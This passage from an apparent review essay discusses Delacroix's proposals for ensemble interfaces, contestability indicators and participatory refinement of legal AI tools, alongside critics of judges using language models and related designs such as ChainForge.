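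She answers that automation wouldn't solve the problem. A system that learns from past rulings would learn from that 92% and project it into the future, which she calls "algorithmic conservatism". Human judges also follow precedent, but they can find reasons to depart from it. They change their minds as they get older, and younger judges with different views eventually replace them. Meeting the person whose case they are deciding can also make them reconsider a generalisation. Biased perception can improve, and van Grunsven thinks a legal system that gave up on perception would lose this means of correction.

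This argument works well against replacing judges with machines, but it is weaker against giving judges advice from a model, because they can still reconsider, retire or meet the parties. Van Grunsven replies that judges may become less willing to challenge a system that seems objective. The correction she relies on can also be slow. It was Congress that responded to the courts' narrow reading of the disability law, by amending the law in 2008.

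Van Grunsven also sees a possible benefit in judges explaining their discretionary decisions to a system that looks for known patterns of bias, which she compares to a sparring partner. This suggests that the technology could sharpen or dull moral perception depending on its design, and Delacroix would agree.

### Keeping models out of legal interpretation

Other critics would rather judges did not use language models to interpret law at all, at least for now. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) call the practice "Potemkin interpretation", after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great. They argue that any empirical method of interpretation must be consistent enough to trust and must measure what it is meant to measure. They examined the experiments that supporters of language models rely on and found the results brittle and often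 arbitrary. They conclude that the models are "not yet fit for purpose" in judges' chambers.

Pruss and Allen think that deciding what a law means is inherently a normative judgment. In their view, a judge who relies on a model's account of ordinary meaning replaces this judgment with a prediction of what many other people would say. They think this kind of crowdsourcing lacks democratic legitimacy, even when the prediction is accurate. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) add that private interests shape the models and make them unreliable for determining what words mean.

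Scher makes the more technical objection that consulting a language model may break judicial ethics rules. These rules restrict ex parte communications, in which a judge discusses a case with someone while the parties are absent. The parties can't respond to a model's suggestion if they never heard it. The objection fits rather well with Delacroix's view that users treat the model as a conversational partner.

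Delacroix shares much of this criticism, especially Pruss and Allen's point that interpretation involves a normative choice. But she wants to redesign the tools, as do Nielsen and Swoopes, who see interface design as essential to governing legal AI. A ban would be simpler to explain, and it would protect judges from any influence that comes from asking a model what a law means. Its supporters can also reasonably say that nobody should expose courts to a risk to find out whether a better interface would reduce it.

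A ban on models interpreting the law would still let judges use them for tasks that seem harmless. Suppose a judge asks for a two-page summary of a 300-page transcript, and the summary omits a witness's remark that the defendant always handed over her wages to her husband. The model has affected what the judge will think about without interpreting any law. If Delacroix is right about moral perception, summaries like this could do as much damage as legal advice, and they are among the uses judges are most comfortable with.

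## How Delacroix would redesign the tools

Delacroix proposes an ensemble interface, which puts the same question to more than one model and shows the judge the differing answers side by side. This is an obvious remedy if a single answer can narrow what the judge notices. Her other proposals concern how a tool should point out contested questions and who should control how it does so.

### Ensemble interfaces

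The name comes from a standard technique in machine learning. Engineers train, for example, five models on different samples of the same data and take a majority vote of their predictions. If three models predict that a borrower will repay a loan and two predict default, the system reports that the borrower will repay. The vote is often more accurate than any one model, because each model picks up different quirks from its own sample and the resulting errors tend to cancel out.

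Delacroix would keep the five models but drop the vote. Her interface would show every output and document which differences in data or settings led to it. The idea goes back to *Diachronic interpretability and machine learning systems* (Delacroix, 2022), written before ChatGPT existed. In it, she asked why a system that people can interpret today might not be interpretable in five or ten years. One reason is that society changes, so what a system has learned may stop being useful. The other is that people may lose the ability to interpret its outputs. *Keep the change*, a post from the law and computation research project COHUBICOL, recounts her warning about "normative holidays", in which people leave judgment to a system until their "normative muscles" waste away. Her remedy was "ensemble contestability", and in her slides she stresses that groups as well as individuals should be able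 to contest outputs over time.

In "Designing with Uncertainty", Delacroix applies the idea to language models. In the 2022 version, the models differed in their data samples or algorithms. Here they might also differ in the values or group perspectives their training data was chosen to reflect, so a difference between two outputs can reveal a difference in values.

Delacroix offers "transitional conversational spaces" as one design direction among several, for democratic discussion in general. She draws on the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, who wrote about the transitional objects (a blanket, for instance) that help a child move between an inner world and a shared one. Unions, religious communities and civic associations once gave adults somewhere to try out a moral view before defending it in public, and Delacroix thinks a suitably designed model could partly serve the same purpose. She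 doesn't want it to replace meeting people face to face.

Dropping the vote is a disadvantage when a question has a right answer. To check whether a cited case exists, for example, one good answer with a link to the source is usually more useful than five unmerged answers. An ensemble interface is worthwhile only when the question is open to interpretation.

The documentation may be harder to produce than the outputs. Each model's explanation of its answer would be more generated text and might not describe the real cause. Retraining a model without some of its training material and seeing whether the answer changes would be more reliable, but it is expensive, and a court would need the developer's help to do it.

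### Contestability indicators and open questions

Delacroix and colleagues also propose a contestability indicator, which marks the parts of an output that depend on a contested interpretation. Unlike an ensemble, which needs several models, it could work with one. In their example, software that reviews a student's essay on religious themes in literature would separate technical problems with the writing from points where readers from different cultures might disagree. It would add open questions about those points instead of calling the essay biased.

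The indicator has to identify what people disagree about, and an older model did badly at this in Scher's small test on ambiguous legal texts. A missing mark can also mislead, because a reader who sees two sentences out of ten marked as contested will naturally take the other eight as settled. An indicator trained on English case law in the 1980s might well have left the marital rape exemption unmarked.

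### An illustration

In the invented case of the forty daily messages, the judge got one answer, coercive control, with a precedent and a confidence of 85%. The display below, also invented, shows what an ensemble interface might display instead.

| What the model mainly learned from | Its answer | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Published family court judgments | Probably not coercive control | He made no threats, and courts were evenly split in the 12 similar cases without threats |
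| Research and training material from domestic abuse services | Coercive control | By demanding photographs, he made her prove where she was |
| General writing about relationships | Unclear | Many couples share their locations, but few ask for proof |

Below the table, the interface might link to the precedent so the judge can check it. A contestability indicator might mark the issue of whether monitoring without threats can count as coercive control. The interface might then display the question, "What happened on days when she didn't send a photograph?"

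A judge who sees only the 85% mainly has to decide whether to trust it. The longer display shows that much of the disagreement is about what the photographs mean. The question at the end is about interpretation, but it could also help the judge find missing evidence. If the judge questions the witness again, she might say, for example, that he turned up at her office, which would make the case much easier.

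The illustration favors the design because its three answers are short and differ for clear reasons. Real models might produce three nearly identical paragraphs, or disagree in ways that nobody could trace to their training.

### Letting a profession change the tool

Someone has to decide which models go into the ensemble, what counts as contested and when the tool should ask a question. Delacroix thinks no designer can settle these choices in advance, because the right way to express ethical uncertainty changes as a profession's values change. She therefore wants systems to have tinkerability, meaning that a community of users can experiment with how the system behaves and change it.

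Through participatory refinement, the community would decide what to change. In the healthcare version that Delacroix and colleagues sketch, doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would agree on when software should raise the possibility of domestic violence and how it should word the concern. They would then revise both based on experience. The software would need to track the group's changes and help its members compare alternatives.

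Participatory refinement differs from personal settings, which let each user adjust a tool alone. If one judge switched off the question about the photographs, colleagues might never learn that anyone found it annoying. With participatory refinement, the judge would have to raise the complaint with the group, and the resulting argument is much of what Delacroix wants from the process.

Participatory refinement also differs from active learning, a standard way to train a model with less human labour. In active learning, people label the examples for which the model's predictions are least certain, and engineers retrain the model on those labels. Suppose a court had a model that sorted messages into "coercive" and "not coercive". Active learning would have judges label the borderline messages, which would make the model better at predicting their labels. In participatory refinement, judges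 who disagreed about whether monitoring without threats is coercive might add a third category for it. The model's predictions might be no more accurate afterwards, but its categories would reflect the judges' doubt more faithfully.

In a January 2026 interview about the paper with Real World Data Science, Delacroix gave the example of a GP (a family doctor) who flags an output as dangerous because it left out key diagnostic tools. Other GPs then discuss how the system should express incompleteness. A profession could plausibly improve a tool this way, but missing diagnostic tools are a gap in information, so the example shows participatory refinement applied to epistemic uncertainty. The group would find it harder to agree on what to do about a hermeneutic doubt, since its members may disagree about whether the output was wrong at all.

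Development by a community has some precedent. Delacroix cites Masakhane, a grassroots project on machine translation for African languages. Its participants voted on public meeting agendas and moved freely between roles. But Masakhane built its own technology, while a court that rents access to a commercial chatbot can usually change the chatbot's instructions but not its training.

Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, used a three-stage participatory process to develop an interface that helps social counsellors understand and challenge a system for detecting welfare fraud. Their interface is for people who contest a decision from outside, while Delacroix is mostly concerned with the professionals who make decisions. But it shows that participatory design can produce an interface for contesting a system's output.

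### Two other designs for legal tools

In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman make the more practical complaint that a chat window shows one answer from one model and hides how much the answer might have varied. They demonstrate an alternative with ChainForge, an existing open-source tool that sends many versions of a question to several models at once, repeats each as often as the user likes, and saves everything in a file that others can inspect.

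They tried it on *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), in which Judge Newsom had asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping". In March 2025 they asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 the question ten times each. GPT-4's answer was yes eight times and leaned towards yes twice. Gemini's leaned towards no all ten times. Each model was almost perfectly consistent, so measuring confidence by repeating the question to either one alone would have suggested high confidence in its answer. Only comparing the two models revealed the disagreement, which is the best concrete evidence here for showing several models side by side.

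Delacroix also uses this experiment to make an argument about who controls how the tools express uncertainty. Newsom had originally consulted Bard, Gemini's predecessor, which replied that the question was "a matter of opinion". That reply was a fair expression of hermeneutic uncertainty, but a year later it had disappeared, and judges had no say in the change.

Nielsen and colleagues also describe a reading tool that avoids the problem of summaries leaving out a crucial remark. It keeps the whole document on screen and shows the less important words in lighter grey. In some experiments with such reading aids, people finished up to 30% faster and understood more. A witness's comment about handing over her wages might appear in pale grey, but the judge could still see it.

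These tools help users notice errors and variation in a model's output. Unlike Delacroix's proposed ensemble, ChainForge doesn't use models chosen to represent different values, and it doesn't explain why models disagree. But ChainForge has been built, whereas "Designing with Uncertainty" describes how someone might build an ensemble interface and reports no prototype.

Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga, in *When AI Should Refuse to Decide* (2026), propose a system that can report that the law gives no determinate answer. They call this "formal irresolution". Their system would give a definite answer where the law is clear, set out the competing obligations where it is contested, and warn the user where it may have missed something.

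Nanda and colleagues use a database of 377 provisions from three biodiversity treaties, in which legal experts have recorded who owes what to whom. Software can compare the entries to find where a state has incompatible duties under two treaties, so the method doesn't depend on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. In their worked example, researchers collect marine organisms in a country's coastal waters and the adjoining high seas, using an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge. The duty to give notice before collecting is clear, but it is contested whether the community must receive a share of the benefits. This is because one treaty's rule on traditional knowledge doesn't cover the high seas, and the treaty that does apply there doesn't settle how the two treaties relate.

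The only test of the database measured how well four language models could find the provisions relevant to 15 legal questions. Of the provisions the best model returned, 77% were relevant (its precision), and it found 53% of all the relevant provisions (its recall). The test did not measure whether a system can tell contested law from settled law. But low recall is a problem for that task too, because a system that finds only one side of a conflict will report the law as clear.

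Nanda and colleagues share Delacroix's view that some doubt would remain however much the model knew. Their method suits conflicts between written rules, but the coercive control case instead involves one concept that judges apply differently. A database could record that disagreement, as Nanda and colleagues suggest doing when experts legitimately differ, but only after somebody had noticed it.

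### Would judges have time?

When Nielsen and colleagues repeated Newsom's second experiment, the 30 replies came to nearly 2,000 words, or about eight minutes of reading. The researchers describe judges and their clerks as overworked, and think the labour of comparing answers in a chat window may explain why Newsom took only one from each model in *Snell*. Their software reduces this work by grouping similar sentences and fading repeated words so that differences stand out. But the software compares wording, and two replies can use much the same words while giving them very different weight.

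Participatory refinement also takes time, mostly in meetings. Delacroix and colleagues admit that this conflicts with the usual aim of buying AI to save time. They reply that medicine, teaching and judging stay healthy only if their members keep questioning what the work is for, so the meetings are part of the work. That is a good reason for a profession to hold some meetings, but a court with a two-year backlog will not hold many on that basis, and the reply doesn't address the extra reading in each case. The obvious compromise is to show several readings only when a question seems contested, but that brings back the problem of detecting contested questions.

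### When the models agree

Models that learned from much the same text may agree because they share a blind spot. Newsom's second experiment, in *Deleon*, shows how this could happen. The defendant had pointed a gun at a cashier, taken the money and left within about a minute. Newsom's three models all defined "physically restrained" as requiring tangible force. Yet a contrary precedent bound the court, and Newsom was writing to urge his colleagues to reconsider it. An ensemble of these models would have shown no disagreement on a question where Newsom disagreed with his own court's precedent.

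An ensemble interface might also do harm when its outputs agree on a wrong answer. Nielsen and colleagues cite an experiment by Swoopes and others in which consistent but incorrect outputs led people to doubt their own correct beliefs.

Delacroix proposes choosing training data that differs in ways that matter. She had already noted in her 2022 paper that the rigour of ensemble methods depends heavily on how one selects the data. This should help if the models learn from different material. It will help less if a developer instead gives one large model three sets of instructions, which would be much cheaper. Even with good data, whoever selects it also decides which readings the judge will see.

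### Choosing the welcome answer

A judge who sees three readings can pick the one that supports a decision they have already made. This is a form of the hidden discretion that Pruss and Allen criticise. Nielsen and colleagues cite Liu and Li's study of a court in Shenzhen, where judges reached a decision and then prompted a model to justify it.

Those judges got the answer they wanted from a single chatbot, without an ensemble. An ensemble would at least have shown them other readings. If the court also kept a record of the whole display, an appeal court or the losing party could ask why the judge rejected the other readings. That record seems to me a more important safeguard than the number of answers.

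Seeing other views doesn't guarantee that people will consider them. Delacroix cites Bail and colleagues, who found in 2018 that exposure to opposing political views made people more polarised, especially conservatives. She concludes that the way people encounter a different view matters, and hopes that tentative, exploratory conversation will work better than social media. Judges reading about a case are also in a very different position from voters reading about politics. But the finding is a reason to test whether ensemble interfaces make people more open to other views.

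When a tool expresses doubt, people could even rely on it more. According to Nielsen and colleagues, Kawakami and others found that child protection workers relied more on an algorithm when they were less sure about a family, and a laboratory study of trip planning found a similar pattern. Both studies concern the user's own uncertainty, not uncertainty that a tool displays. But if a tool's displayed doubt made a confident judge unsure, the judge might turn back to it for help. This is one argument for ending with a question that only the witness can answer.

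### Whose norms, and whose certainty?

A profession that controls its own tools may use them to protect its habits. If English judges had configured a model in 1980, they might have told it to treat the marital rape exemption as settled law. Delacroix and colleagues partly address this risk by including patient advocates in their healthcare example, and a court could likewise include lawyers and groups that represent victims and defendants. Delacroix recognises that someone must decide who takes part, but she does not specify how that decision should be made.

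Her preference for collective decisions is also hard to reconcile with her account of normative change, which often begins with one person who senses that something is wrong and who may at first lose every vote. Tinkerability could help if it let a minority run its own version of the tool alongside the official one, so that others could compare them. Otherwise, participatory refinement could build the majority's view of what is doubtful into a tool that everyone has to use.

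Litigants want to know where they stand. If a woman deciding whether to apply for a protective order needs to know her chance of success, three philosophies of coercive control won't help her much. An interface designed this way can show her both how often courts have granted similar orders and how judges disagree. Showing disagreement need not make the law unworkable, because the judge must still issue one ruling, and courts have long published dissenting opinions without that result.

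Nanda and colleagues go further and argue that hiding legal doubt hurts those with the fewest resources. A small island state that can't afford specialist lawyers may accept a model's reading of a treaty without learning that a more favourable one exists. The same could happen to someone without a lawyer in a family court. Both would still need help to use the better reading, but they can't ask for that help if they don't know the reading exists.

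### Acting before the design is fixed

In the 2026 interview, Delacroix urged professionals not to wait for regulators, because regulation may arrive only "when design choices are frozen". King's College London published a similar appeal to professional communities to shape the tools while they are still "plastic enough". The change from Bard to Gemini suggests that design choices may instead keep changing without any input from the professions. Either way, a court has most influence before it signs a contract, when it can still ask for saved records, a choice of models and notice of updates.

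Much of Delacroix's recent work on this is in medicine. In *The art of AI conversation*, published in BJGP Life for GPs, she argues that accuracy is not enough and that tools should support human conversation and understanding. She also co-wrote "GenAI and the changing dynamics of clinical consultations" (Fraile Navarro et al., *British Medical Journal*, 2025), which is about the competencies clinicians need. Skills and design depend on each other, since a doctor who has never learned to question a chatbot's framing is unlikely to ask for a tool that makes questioning it easier. The statisticians' journal that published "Beyond Quantification" has invited responses to the paper, so the engineers who would have to build these systems can raise objections there.
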